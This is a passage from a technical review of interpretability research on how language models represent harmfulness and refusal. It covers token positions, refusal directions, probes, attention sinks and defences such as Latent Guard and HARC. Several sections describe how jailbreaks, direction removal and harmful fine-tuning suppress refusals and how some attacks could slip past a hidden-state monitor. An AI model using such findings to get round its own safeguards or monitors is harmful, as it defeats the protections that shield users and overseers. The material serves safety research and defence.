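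Leong and colleagues explain the relay as a shortcut that models learn in safety training. The template is the same in every example and always comes just before the reply, which makes it a convenient place to gather the information for deciding whether to refuse. Their follow-up experiment suggests a broader explanation. They added a quotation mark to the end of "How to make a bomb" and of "How to make a cake" and traced the signal in Gemma 2 2B. The state at the quotation mark had strong effects in the middle layers, much like the template's states, although the mark was part of the user's text. A token may therefore play this role because it follows the request and has little meaning of its own, whether or not it belongs to the template. Reasoning models have a similar arrangement later in the sequence. According to *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), the fixed tokens that close the thinking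 have to retrieve information from the earlier reasoning through attention.

The shortcut explanation also has to account for refusals that do not come from chat training. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Kissane and colleagues, in which base models refused a substantial number of requests without any chat training. Refusal directions from the chat versions also worked in the base models. Chat training may therefore have routed an existing tendency to refuse through the template instead of creating it there.

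### A stronger effect earlier in the prompt

Leong and colleagues' layer-by-layer test covered the template's positions but only one position in the request, the quotation mark. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test over the whole prompt in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*. They copied states, three consecutive layers at a time, from the run on "How to make a bomb?" into the run on "How to make a cake?" and checked whether the model then wrote a complete refusal.

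In Qwen2.5 3B, copying the state at "bomb" had a strong effect from the early layers on, as expected, since this state contains the harmful word itself. Copying the state at the next token, the question mark, had almost no effect in the early layers but the strongest effect of any position in the middle layers. The effect then faded over the following positions and partly returned at the last prompt token. The same sequence appeared in a set of 40 prompt pairs aligned by the position of the harmful word. The further a position was from that word, the deeper the layers where copying its state caused a refusal.

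Hu and colleagues then compared the token after the harmful word with the final token, using 160 pairs and two models. In Llama 3.2 3B, copying only the token after the harmful word caused a refusal in over 60% of cases in the best layers, against about 30% for the final token. When they copied six tokens at once, the final position did slightly better. They attribute the reversal to the short prompts, in which a six-token window ending at the final token also includes the token after the harmful word.

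These results are a serious objection to the idea that the last prompt token contains the whole refusal signal. They are a weaker objection to the broader claim about the post-instruction tokens, because the token after the harmful word can be one of them. In "How to make a bomb?" that token is the question mark, which belongs to the instruction. Without the question mark, it is the end-of-turn marker, which is also where Arditi and colleagues found the best direction for both Llama 3 models. Together, the two studies suggest that in some models the signal is strongest just after the harmful content, whether that token belongs to the instruction or the template.

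A higher refusal rate doesn't quite show that refusal is determined at the earlier position. A state copied in at position 22 can affect five more prompt positions and every token of the reply, while one copied in at position 27 can affect only the reply, and the rest of the prompt still describes a cake. As a result, in some of Hu and colleagues' runs the model began with "I'm", as a refusal would, but continued with "happy" instead of "sorry". Counting only complete refusals therefore favours states that can affect many later positions. It also exposes a weakness in the argument's first premise, which guarantees only that the last prompt token contains enough information to predict one word.

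### Template probes on the model's reply

If the refusal signal existed only in the template, a probe trained there should fail elsewhere. Leong and colleagues tested this by training a difference-in-means probe for harmfulness at every layer and template position, then applying the probes to the first 50 tokens of the models' replies. The harmless replies came from ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones came from successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

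In Llama 3 8B, probes from the middle layers classified the replies fairly accurately, with about the same accuracy at all 50 positions. Probes from each of the five template positions gave similar results. The signal that a probe finds in the template is therefore not unique to the template, so "anchoring" can only mean that the model uses the template's signal when it starts its reply.

The test doesn't show whether the probes detected harmful content in the replies or in the requests. Each reply matched its request in harmfulness, and every token of a reply can attend to the request, so a probe might score well by detecting only whether the request was harmful. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher would need harmless replies to harmful requests, such as refusals.

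Whatever the probes detect, they helped defend against jailbreaks. Leong and colleagues used a probe to score each token of the reply and added the harmfulness direction whenever the score passed a threshold. This cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, from 94.3% to 11.9% on Gemma 2 9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% on Llama 3 8B.

The probes also showed a difference between successful and failed jailbreaks when applied to the template itself. At every template position in Llama 3 8B, successful jailbreaks reduced the share of states that a probe classed as harmful. With failed jailbreaks, the share at the last few positions started low and rose sharply in the middle layers. This is consistent with the model gathering its evidence of harm in the template, but the results would look the same if successful jailbreaks weakened the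 signal within the request, because every later position would then receive less of it.

### One direction or several

In this argument, refusal is a single signal that is either present or absent at a position. If there are several kinds of refusal, each with its own direction, a search using one kind of prompt finds only one of those directions.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions a researcher needs in order to control refusal. They define the steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both cause and suppress a behaviour, such that adding more brings little improvement. To remove $k$ directions at once, they place them in the rows of a matrix $V_k$ and subtract the part of the state $h$ that lies in the space they span:

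$$h' = (I - P_k)\,h, \qquad P_k = V_k^{\top}\big(V_k V_k^{\top}\big)^{\dagger} V_k$$

The dagger marks a generalised inverse. With $k = 1$, this is the same as removing a single refusal direction. They tested one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B.

One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests in both models, which agrees with Arditi and colleagues. More than one direction could do this. In Qwen, directions extracted in three different ways all gave effective control, and in Llama two of the three did. A direction that controls refusal is therefore not necessarily the one the model uses.

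Five directions were not enough to control refusals when Wang and colleagues instructed the models to refuse everything, including harmless questions such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Removing the directions had little effect in Llama. In Qwen, it changed the refusals but also made the text less coherent.

The two sets of directions come from different token positions, which complicates this comparison. Wang and colleagues took both from the last token of a sequence, but the sequence was the prompt alone for harmful requests and a question followed by a complete response for general refusals. Some of the apparent difference in dimensionality may therefore come from the position and not from the kind of refusal. This problem does not affect the finding that the directions from harmful requests, which suppressed ordinary safety refusals, did little against instructed refusals.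 The models can evidently refuse without relying much on the signal that Arditi and colleagues identified.

Joad and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as a person. They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen 7B model. In Gemma, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, and several pairs were near 0. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for incomplete or impossible requests.

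Adding the directions nevertheless had much the same effect on how often the models refused. At the strength reported for Gemma, each of the 11 directions made the model refuse 92% to 100% of the prompts that warranted a refusal and 93% to 100% of those that did not. With rates this high, differences between the directions would be hard to detect. Joad and colleagues report similar trade-offs at lower strengths, with exceptions. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rate at about 50%. The directions differed more in the wording they produced. One made the model stress that it isn't human, another made it say that it did not understand, and others made it warn about safety or the law.

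Joad and colleagues report that removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of refusals in the non-safety categories in place. In a second test, on prompts pooled from all the categories, removing the same direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals, depending on the model, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 70% to 87%. A single direction can therefore account for most kinds of refusal if the prompts used to find it include those kinds. The original search used 128 harmful instructions, all of them requests for something dangerous or illegal, so it left out the other kinds.

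Mistaken refusals may involve even more directions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) examined how states vary within each group of refused prompts. It took substantially more components to account for 80% of the variation among refused harmless prompts than among refused harmful ones, so removing one or two directions may miss much of what drives mistaken refusals. However, some of those components may reflect only the variety of the prompts and have no influence on the reply.

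Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break the directions into features. They found a core of features that many kinds of refusal share and a long tail of features specific to a few kinds. They read these features at a single position just before the reply, which they call the model's decision state. They leave earlier positions to future work and note that features there may reflect the content of the request more than the coming reply.

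## The judgment of harmfulness at the end of the instruction

A model can judge a request harmful and still answer it, or refuse a request that it judges harmless. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) drew this distinction to explain why safety prompts, which tell a model to avoid harm, lead to more refusals. Such a prompt might help the model recognise harm, or the model might already recognise it and the prompt might only make refusal more likely.

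Zhao and colleagues argue in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* that the judgment of harmfulness and the decision to refuse also appear at different positions. In the 27-token example, the judgment would be at position 22, the last instruction token, and the decision at position 27, the last prompt token.

### One label for two properties

Most datasets cannot test this claim because harm and refusal almost always coincide in them, as they do in Arditi and colleagues' test data. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), which studies a reasoning model, derives its directions from 100 harmful instructions, all of which the model refused, and 100 everyday instructions. The model also refused every harmful prompt in the test set. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) defines its refusal direction as the difference between 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, so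 the prompts are grouped by harmfulness rather than by whether the model refused them.

A simple model shows what goes wrong. Suppose that harm shifts a state by a vector $a$ and the decision to refuse shifts it by a vector $b$:

$$x = x_0 + H a + R b$$

Here $H$ is 1 for a harmful request and $R$ is 1 if the model refuses; otherwise each is 0. If $H$ and $R$ are equal for every prompt, the difference in means is $a + b$, and more data of the same kind will not separate $a$ from $b$. Separating them also requires harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse and harmless requests that it does, which gives a design with four cells. The states in this table are invented, with $a = (2, 0)$, $b = (0, 3)$ and $x_0 = (0, 0)$.

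| Request | Reply | Example | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | refusal | "How do I make a bomb?" | (2, 3) |
| harmful | answer | a request for a weapon that the model fulfils | (2, 0) |
| harmless | refusal | "Where can I shoot a good photo?" | (0, 3) |
| harmless | answer | "How do I make a cake?" | (0, 0) |

With all four cells, the researcher can compare harmful and harmless requests that got the same kind of reply, and average the two comparisons:

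$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\bar{x}_{\text{harmful, refused}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless, refused}}) + (\bar{x}_{\text{harmful, accepted}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless, accepted}})\big]$$

This gives (2, 0), as it should. With only the first and last rows of the table, the direction is (2, 3), and the four states score 13, 4, 9 and 0 along it. A threshold halfway between 13 and 0 puts the harmful request that the model answered on the harmless side and the photo question on the harmful side. A researcher who trained this probe on harm labels would unknowingly have built one that detects refusal.

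The two extra cells are harder to fill because they consist of a model's mistakes, which differ between models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, took 75 small models from separate pretraining runs and gave each the same safety training twice. They then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Two copies from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a corrected correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for two runs on the same data with different random seeds. Researchers therefore have to sort prompts into the four cells separately for each model.

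### Which cluster the mistakes join

Zhao and colleagues filled the four cells with plain instructions, leaving out jailbreaks. They used the two cells where the model behaved as intended as reference clusters and checked which cluster each mistake was closer to. One version of their score is a difference of cosine similarities, where $\mu$ stands for a cluster:

$$s(x) = \cos(x, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(x, \mu_{\text{harmless, accepted}})$$

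At the last instruction token, the mistakes clustered by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to the refused harmful ones, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the accepted harmless ones. At the last prompt token, both kinds of mistake clustered instead by whether the model had refused. Zhao and colleagues also tested the other post-instruction positions and the last few tokens of the instruction, but the last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of mistake clustered by harmfulness in every model.

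The result at the last prompt token has another possible explanation. The states there might still be grouped by the model's judgment of harmfulness, which could be wrong for some requests. The model would then answer a harmful request because it judged it harmless, and the clusters would look exactly the same. Zhao and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and rely on a steering experiment to rule it out.

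Harmfulness may still be readable from the states at the last prompt token even when they cluster by behaviour. In the invented example, the state (2, 0) is closer to (0, 0) than to (2, 3), so the harmful request that the model answered joins the harmless cluster, but the first number still separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly. Clustering shows only which property has the larger effect on the state at a position.

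Zhao and colleagues report in their slides that the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. This is low but above the value expected by chance, which *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) puts at 0.012 for two unrelated directions in OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion parameters.

It is less clear that the low cosine between the two directions means they represent different concepts. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the harmfulness direction as the result of applying the same harmful and harmless dataset at a different token position, and they compute both directions this way. If only the position differs, the low cosine shows that the model represents the contrast between harmful and harmless differently at the two positions. Deciding which concept each direction represents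 requires other evidence, from the model's mistakes or from steering.

### The reply-inversion task

Steering with either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't show how the two directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it should lead to opposite replies. They rewrote each request as a statement about the user and added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model was to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. An unsteered model should thus answer a harmful request with a word of agreement and a harmless one with a word that often begins a refusal.

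The slides give one example of each kind:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| make a cake | "No" | added: "Certainly" | added: "No" |
| make a bomb | "Certainly" | subtracted: "No" | added: "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction to an ordinary harmless request leads to a refusal, and adding it here leads to "Certainly". A changed judgment of harmfulness would have the same effects. A vector that only promoted refusal words could not produce both results, so this is the best evidence that the direction represents something about harm.

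The refusal direction produces "No" in both rows. Zhao and colleagues conclude from the cake example that the direction leaves the model's judgment unchanged, since a model that judged the cake harmful would answer "Certainly". But a vector that promotes refusal words would also produce "No", and a strong enough push towards "No" could hide a change in judgment. The bomb example is more informative because the refusal direction changes a correct "Certainly" to "No", which would mean that making a bomb could not cause harm. The simplest explanation is that the vector promotes "No" regardless of the question.

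jamies, a reader of Zhao and colleagues' forum post, objected that "No" is an answer and not a refusal. A model that refused would decline to answer the question. If steering with the refusal direction mostly yields "No", the direction has failed to cause a refusal here, which perhaps weakens the claim that it controls refusal at all.

Zhao replied that the name mainly describes what the direction does. It makes a model produce words that express refusal, and the specific words depend on the context. He suggested that models learn during fine-tuning to use such words in response to certain prompts, but left open whether the models also represent the more general idea of declining to answer. When asked what would happen without the forced choice between two words, he said he expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer with something like "No".

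The reply concedes much of the objection and narrows the original claim, since promoting certain opening words is less than deciding to refuse. The model's computation at the last prompt token could then be closer to choosing its first word than to deciding whether to help. The harmfulness result doesn't depend on this question, because "Certainly" is neither a refusal nor a word that often begins one.

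### Latent Guard

If a model represents a request as harmful even when it answers it, a monitor can use that representation. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier called Latent Guard, which labels a request by the cluster that the model's internal state for that request falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta fine-tuned to flag unsafe content, on harmful requests that the chat model had not refused and harmless requests that it had.

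The largest reported difference was on persuasion prompts, which wrap a harmful request in an argument for answering it. Latent Guard detected 75% of those that worked against Qwen2, and Llama Guard 3 detected 17.8%. Because all of these prompts are harmful, the comparison does not measure false alarms. Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

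The success on persuasion prompts supports the paper's account of some jailbreaks. For jailbreak prompts in general, the states at the last prompt token moved away from the refusal cluster, but for some kinds of jailbreak, the states at the last instruction token stayed close to the harmful cluster. On this account, the model represents the request as harmful but answers it anyway. Other jailbreaks weaken the signal of harm, and a guard that reads only that signal will probably miss them.

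Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. According to their project page, the harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged, so Latent Guard kept working on models that no longer refused. This makes sense if the fine-tuning changed only how the judgment of harmfulness affects the reply.

Zhao and colleagues also report on the page that the fine-tuning had minimal impact on the models' beliefs about refusal, which they read from the clusters at the last prompt token. This is harder to reconcile with the clustering result, because if the states at that token still resemble those of refused requests after the model has stopped refusing, they no longer track its behaviour. In the abstract, they make the claim only about harmfulness.

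### Harmfulness probes in the template

Leong and colleagues also report reading harmfulness, but at the template positions, where Zhao and colleagues found that states cluster by behaviour. Leong and colleagues could not separate harmfulness from refusal with their labels. Their harmless prompts came from a cleaned version of Alpaca that excludes content likely to trigger refusals, so almost no harmless requests were refused. They also studied only safety-tuned models, which refuse most plainly worded harmful requests.

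Their probes are ambiguous in the same way. The harmfulness probe is their compliance measure with the sign reversed, so they use the same contrast to measure the model's willingness to answer in one experiment and the harmfulness of the request in another.

Their jailbreak results come closer to testing whether the probes detect harmfulness or refusal, because every jailbreak contains a harmful request and only the outcome differs. A probe that detects only harmfulness should score successful and failed jailbreaks alike. Their probes classed successful jailbreaks as harmful less often than failed ones, as a refusal probe would. But one of the two attacks, PAIR, rewrites the request, so the model may have represented its successful versions as less harmful. The probes probably detect a mixture of both properties. Training probes at each template position on all four combinations of harmful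 or harmless requests and refusal or compliance would show how much each property contributes.

### Wording and the final token

Harmful requests that cluster together may also be similarly worded. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's state in the last layer to separate malicious from harmless prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on prompts from the datasets they were trained on. A classifier that only counts words and word pairs scored 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%, on the same kind of data.

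The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the malicious prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled most of these harmless prompts malicious, and their accuracy fell to 8% to 37%. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts so that they no longer followed the pattern of the originals, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%. The probes also labelled as malicious 40% to 80% of safe questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

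Zhao and colleagues' four cells guard against part of this problem. Harmless requests that models refuse often contain risky words, like "shoot" in the photo question. If the last instruction token tracked such words, it would group these requests with the harmful ones, but it groups them with the harmless ones. The design protects less against differences in sentence structure. If the harmful requests that the model answers come from the same collections as those it refuses, both may share a format that the harmless requests lack.

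The last instruction token is especially sensitive to differences in format because, unlike the last prompt token, it may be a question mark, a full stop or a noun. In one pair shown by Leong and colleagues, the harmless request ends with a full stop and the harmful one with the word "software". If harmful prompts lack final punctuation more often, the difference in means at this position will partly reflect the difference between a noun and a full stop. Using requests that all end in the same token would remove the problem. Reply inversion is less open to this doubt, since a vector that represented only punctuation would be unlikely to change "No" to "Certainly".

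### Separating harm from refusal in later experiments

Several studies in 2026 kept either harm or refusal roughly constant and varied the other. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, examined attacks that spread a harmful goal over several messages, using three attack methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the attacker's message by comparing attacks with harmless conversations. They computed a second direction at the end-of-turn marker by comparing successful attacks with failed ones, so all the conversations used for it had a harmful goal.

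The harmfulness and success directions were only weakly aligned. The harmfulness direction separated attacks from harmless conversations better as the conversation went on, and worse when Husieva and Alvarez removed the earlier messages, so the signal depends on earlier messages as well as the current one. The success direction was less consistent across models and attack methods. They treat it only as a proxy for refusal, since an attack can also fail because the model gives a useless answer. They ran no causal test. The harmfulness directions also differed between attack methods, so each may partly reflect the style of one method.

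*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) studies harmless requests that Gemma 2 9B refuses, such as questions about its system prompt. Adding the vector for the difference between harmful and normal requests at layer 20 raised the frequency of words about unsafe content in the refusals from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random vectors, the figure was 1.13 to 2.16. A vector that carried only the decision to refuse would have changed these refusals little, so this one also carries information about harm. However, the result concerns the reasons the model gives, and a model can write about safety without having judged the request unsafe.

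Two other results fit less well. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports that harmless requests the model had refused overlapped with requests it had answered along the refusal direction at layer 11. If that direction tracked refusal, the refused harmless requests should have been near the refused harmful ones, as in Zhao and colleagues' clusters at the last prompt token. The direction came from refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones, so it may mostly represent harm at that layer.

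The second result is that two directions can be geometrically distinct and still predict behaviour about equally poorly. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), the direction that best matched the decision to refuse had a cosine of 0.06 with the harm direction. The refusal direction predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.648, and the harm direction with an AUROC of 0.640. The paper concludes that refusal in the tested models is spread over many directions.

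Chua and colleagues found that the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends on the layer as well as the token position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between the two directions peaks around layer 12 and falls through layers 20 to 28. The directions largely coincide around layer 12, so a researcher working there could miss a distinction that is visible at layer 27. Some successful PAIR jailbreaks in their analysis also activate the refusal direction at the end of the prompt and not the harmfulness direction, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues' account of jailbreaks would predict.

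### How training links the judgment to the refusal

Because these signals are separate, it is unclear how the judgment comes to affect the reply. Reblitz-Richardson studied this in OLMo-3, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout its training. He tracked a small set of directions that separate moral from neutral content and compared them with the refusal direction. The moral directions formed during pretraining, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.999 with their final pretrained form. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, and later training left them in place.

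By contrast, the refusal direction's cosine with its nearest equivalent in the base model was only 0.155, about twice what a matched control produced, and the cosine did not rise during late pretraining. This suggests that safety training built most of the refusal mechanism and attached it to an existing representation of harmfulness. The experiments in *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* are consistent with this. Harmfulness directions from late pretraining could steer the chat model modestly, and those from any checkpoint after pretraining steered it much more effectively. The weaker effect of the pretraining directions may also be due to the rotation, since a direction from before fine-tuning would no longer line up exactly.

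To test what refusal depends on in OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson patched parts of the moral directions between 42 pairs of matched requests. Patching a larger part changed the model's moral judgments more, but it changed refusal no more than patching a single harm direction did. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral directions. Refusal therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm, and not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong. Only OLMo-3 had a full causal test, but a smaller check suggested that refusal in Llama 3.1 8B depends on broader moral content.

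He also compared the refusal direction with a moral-judgment direction at the same token, so that a difference in position couldn't be mistaken for a difference in concept. The cosines were 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen2.5 7B. He interprets the first two as evidence that the models actively separate refusal from moral judgment. However, the states at that token vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, where unrelated directions can have cosines of up to 0.4 or 0.5. The low values therefore show no detectable link between the two directions, but they don't establish active separation.

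Some researchers regard the weak link as a flaw and try to strengthen it. Chua and colleagues' method, HARC, fine-tunes a model so that harmful requests activate both directions, each at its own position. With $p_{\text{harm}}$ as the cosine between the state at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, $p_{\text{ref}}$ as the equivalent for refusal at a post-instruction token, and $m$ as a target value, the loss on a harmful prompt is

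$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

A second loss keeps both low on harmless prompts, and similar loss terms apply to the reply. The method reduced the average success rate of four jailbreak attacks by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5 7B, without increasing refusals of harmless requests. Neither part of $L_h$ makes refusal depend on the judgment of harm, since a model can satisfy each part separately. However, the two directions became more similar in the layers that HARC trained. The training also rewards explicit refusals directly, so the coupling may not explain all of the improvement.

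In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edit the weights instead of fine-tuning. They found that the decision to answer and the judgment that a request is safe lie along nearly orthogonal directions, and they calculated the smallest weight changes that would align them. Across 12 models, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 11.45% higher than with the best competing method. An edit that only made refusal more likely would reduce jailbreaks but increase mistaken refusals, so the higher F1 score suggests that replies came to depend more on the judgment of safety.

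The wording of the training data also affects the link. Typical safety training examples contain a stock refusal sentence followed by an explanation. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that training on the explanations alone reduced mistaken refusals and preserved safety. A model can learn to produce the stock sentence in response to risky words, because the sentence is the same for every harmful request. An explanation has to fit the particular request, which probably makes the model rely more on its judgment of harmfulness.

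Coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely could make monitoring less effective. Latent Guard works because a jailbreak can suppress refusal and leave the judgment of harm intact. Chua and colleagues intend their training to ensure that an attack that suppresses one direction must also suppress the other. Such attacks should be harder to find, but one that succeeded would be more likely to evade a monitor at the last instruction token.

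## Attention sinks and turn-boundary tokens

The last instruction token and the last prompt token both come after the request. In many attention heads, however, the position with the most weight is the first token of the text, which comes before the request and is usually the same marker in every conversation. This is the most common kind of attention sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measure it for each head by averaging the weight that all $T$ positions give to the first token:

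$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i1}$$

A head counts as having a sink if its average attention to the first token is above 0.3. In Llama 3 8B, 99.0% of heads have a sink in the base model and 98.9% in the chat model, so chat training hardly changes how common sinks are. Sinks also depend little on the first token's meaning, since 91.2% of the base model's heads still had one when the input was random tokens.

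### Why softmax attention produces sinks

According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a widely discussed explanation for sinks is that softmax weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant to a head. For example, one head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Suppose this head is processing position 27 and there is no apostrophe. If all 27 positions had the same score, each would get a weight of 1/27, and the head would add the average of 27 unrelated value vectors to the residual stream. If the first token's score is instead 8 higher than each of the others, it gets 99.1% of the weight. The first token's value vector is usually very short, so the head adds almost nothing.

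Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a simple task requires a sink. Each sequence contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, and at every other position it must output zero. If a one-layer model puts substantial attention weight on ordinary tokens where the output should be zero, their value vectors must be close to zero, and the model then can't produce their average at the trigger. To make its error vanish, the model therefore has to put nearly all its attention weight on the first token at every position except the trigger. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one non-trigger position.

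Ran-Milo also constructed a solution without a sink, using ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to add up to one. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to one billion parameters with unnormalised sigmoid attention and found no sinks. Sinks therefore result from normalised attention, not from language modelling in general.

### Very large activations

Sink tokens often have extremely large values, called massive activations, in a few coordinates of their states. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that these can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than other tokens' activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them in Llama 2 7B to the MLP in the second layer. They stay in the residual stream until the MLP in the 31st of 32 layers adds values that roughly cancel them.

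In the layers between, these values hide most of the state's other content, because each layer rescales a state to a standard length before using it. For example, the hypothetical states (1000, 1, 2) and (1000, −2, 1) both become about (1.73, 0, 0), so an attention head receives nearly the same input from either. The token's key is therefore almost constant, and a head can learn to match it whenever no other token is useful to it.

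Massive activations are not necessary for sinks. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and added a normalisation step to one. This reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of sinks barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%.

### Tokens that gather content

Another reason punctuation and turn delimiters can attract attention is that their states may summarise the text before them. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) tested this with short stories about what several characters like and dislike. Patching the full stops after the preference phrases had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases themselves. With 22 irrelevant tokens inserted after each phrase, the ratio rose to 1.15, so the model evidently relied on the summaries at least as much as on the original words.

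Models vary in how much they use such summaries. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to answer logic questions, then zeroed either the states at full stops and question marks or all the other states. The punctuation was necessary and sufficient for the answer in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of a DeepSeek model's 24, and none of Gemma's. These figures may overstate the role of summaries, because the question mark comes at the end of the prompt. A model that answers from that position needs the position's late-layer state whatever the token is.

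A second experiment avoids this problem. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state at the first full stop with the state from another prompt, then asked about the other prompt's first sentence. In the DeepSeek model, the share of answers that matched the other prompt rose from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell back. Gemma's answers hardly changed. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, also found that removing commas, articles and other minor words lowered benchmark scores. But deleting tokens changes the input, so this is weaker evidence about what those tokens' states contain.

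Attention weights alone aren't enough to distinguish a sink from a summary, and the same kind of token can be either. *House of Cards* (2024) reports massive activations at the first delimiter in Llama 2 7B, but only at the first token in Llama 2 13B. When a delimiter has massive activations, the rescaling described above leaves later layers with little access to any summary it holds. A probe on the raw state might still find that summary in the smaller coordinates, even though the model can barely use it there.

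Some papers use "sink" for a third kind of token. *Reasoning Guard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the token in a short stretch of reasoning that gets the most attention from the tokens after it. The paper uses these tokens to find where a model moves from restating a request to working on it. Every stretch has such a token by definition, so "sink" in this sense doesn't imply that the token lacks useful content.

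### The first token cannot hold a judgment of the request

Because of the causal mask, the first token's state is identical for a bomb request and a cake request in every layer. A probe on that state has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and patching the state from one request to the other changes nothing.

The weight that later positions give it can differ, however. If $a$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to the first token, a head's output is

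$$o_i = a\,v_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad \sum_{j=2}^{i} A_{ij} = 1 - a$$

The value $v_1$ is the same for every request, so a larger $a$ mainly reduces the contributions from the other tokens. For example, if a harmful request raises $a$ from 0.50 to 0.65 and the other weights keep their proportions, those contributions shrink by 30%.

A monitor could in principle use $a$ to detect harmful requests. The information would come from later positions, because $a$ depends on the query at position $i$ and on the keys of the tokens that compete with the first one. The signal would show that the model processed the request differently at one or more of those positions, but not that the first token stored anything about it.

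Deleting the first token is also a poor test of its role in safety. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing this token can badly degrade models that learned to rely on it, even though many of the heads that attend to it contribute little. If a model stopped refusing after the deletion, general damage to the model would be a likely explanation.

The state of a delimiter after the request, such as the end-of-turn marker at position 23, can differ between the two requests. The patching experiments on refusal in the template show that such differences affect replies.

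### Sink divergence and harmful fine-tuning

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, studied sinks in harmful fine-tuning, where someone trains a safety-tuned model on data that includes harmful examples and thereby weakens its refusals. They define the sink token as the position that receives the most attention summed over all heads, which is usually the first token. A head's sink value $\alpha_h$ is the average weight it gives to that token, and its sink divergence is

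$$d_h = \alpha_h(X_m) - \alpha_h(X_r)$$

The set $X_m$ contains harmful prompts with harmful answers, and $X_r$ contains harmful prompts with refusals. A head with an average weight of 0.62 on $X_m$ and 0.55 on $X_r$ has a divergence of +0.07.

Both sets contain harmful prompts, so the measure compares kinds of reply rather than kinds of request. If the prompts are the same in both sets, the causal mask makes attention from the prompt positions identical, and any difference must come from the replies. Differences in length may explain part of this, because refusals are often shorter than harmful answers. Gu and colleagues found that, by their measure, sinks tend to weaken as sequences get longer, and they fix the length when comparing models.

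About half the heads had a positive divergence. When Liu and colleagues raised the share of harmful training data from 0 to 0.5 in a model that already had another defence, the number of such heads rose from 553 to 580. The model also gave more harmful replies as that share grew. The increase in heads is small, and its link to the harmful replies is a correlation.

Their defence, Surgery, adds a penalty for positive divergence to the ordinary fine-tuning loss $f(w)$:

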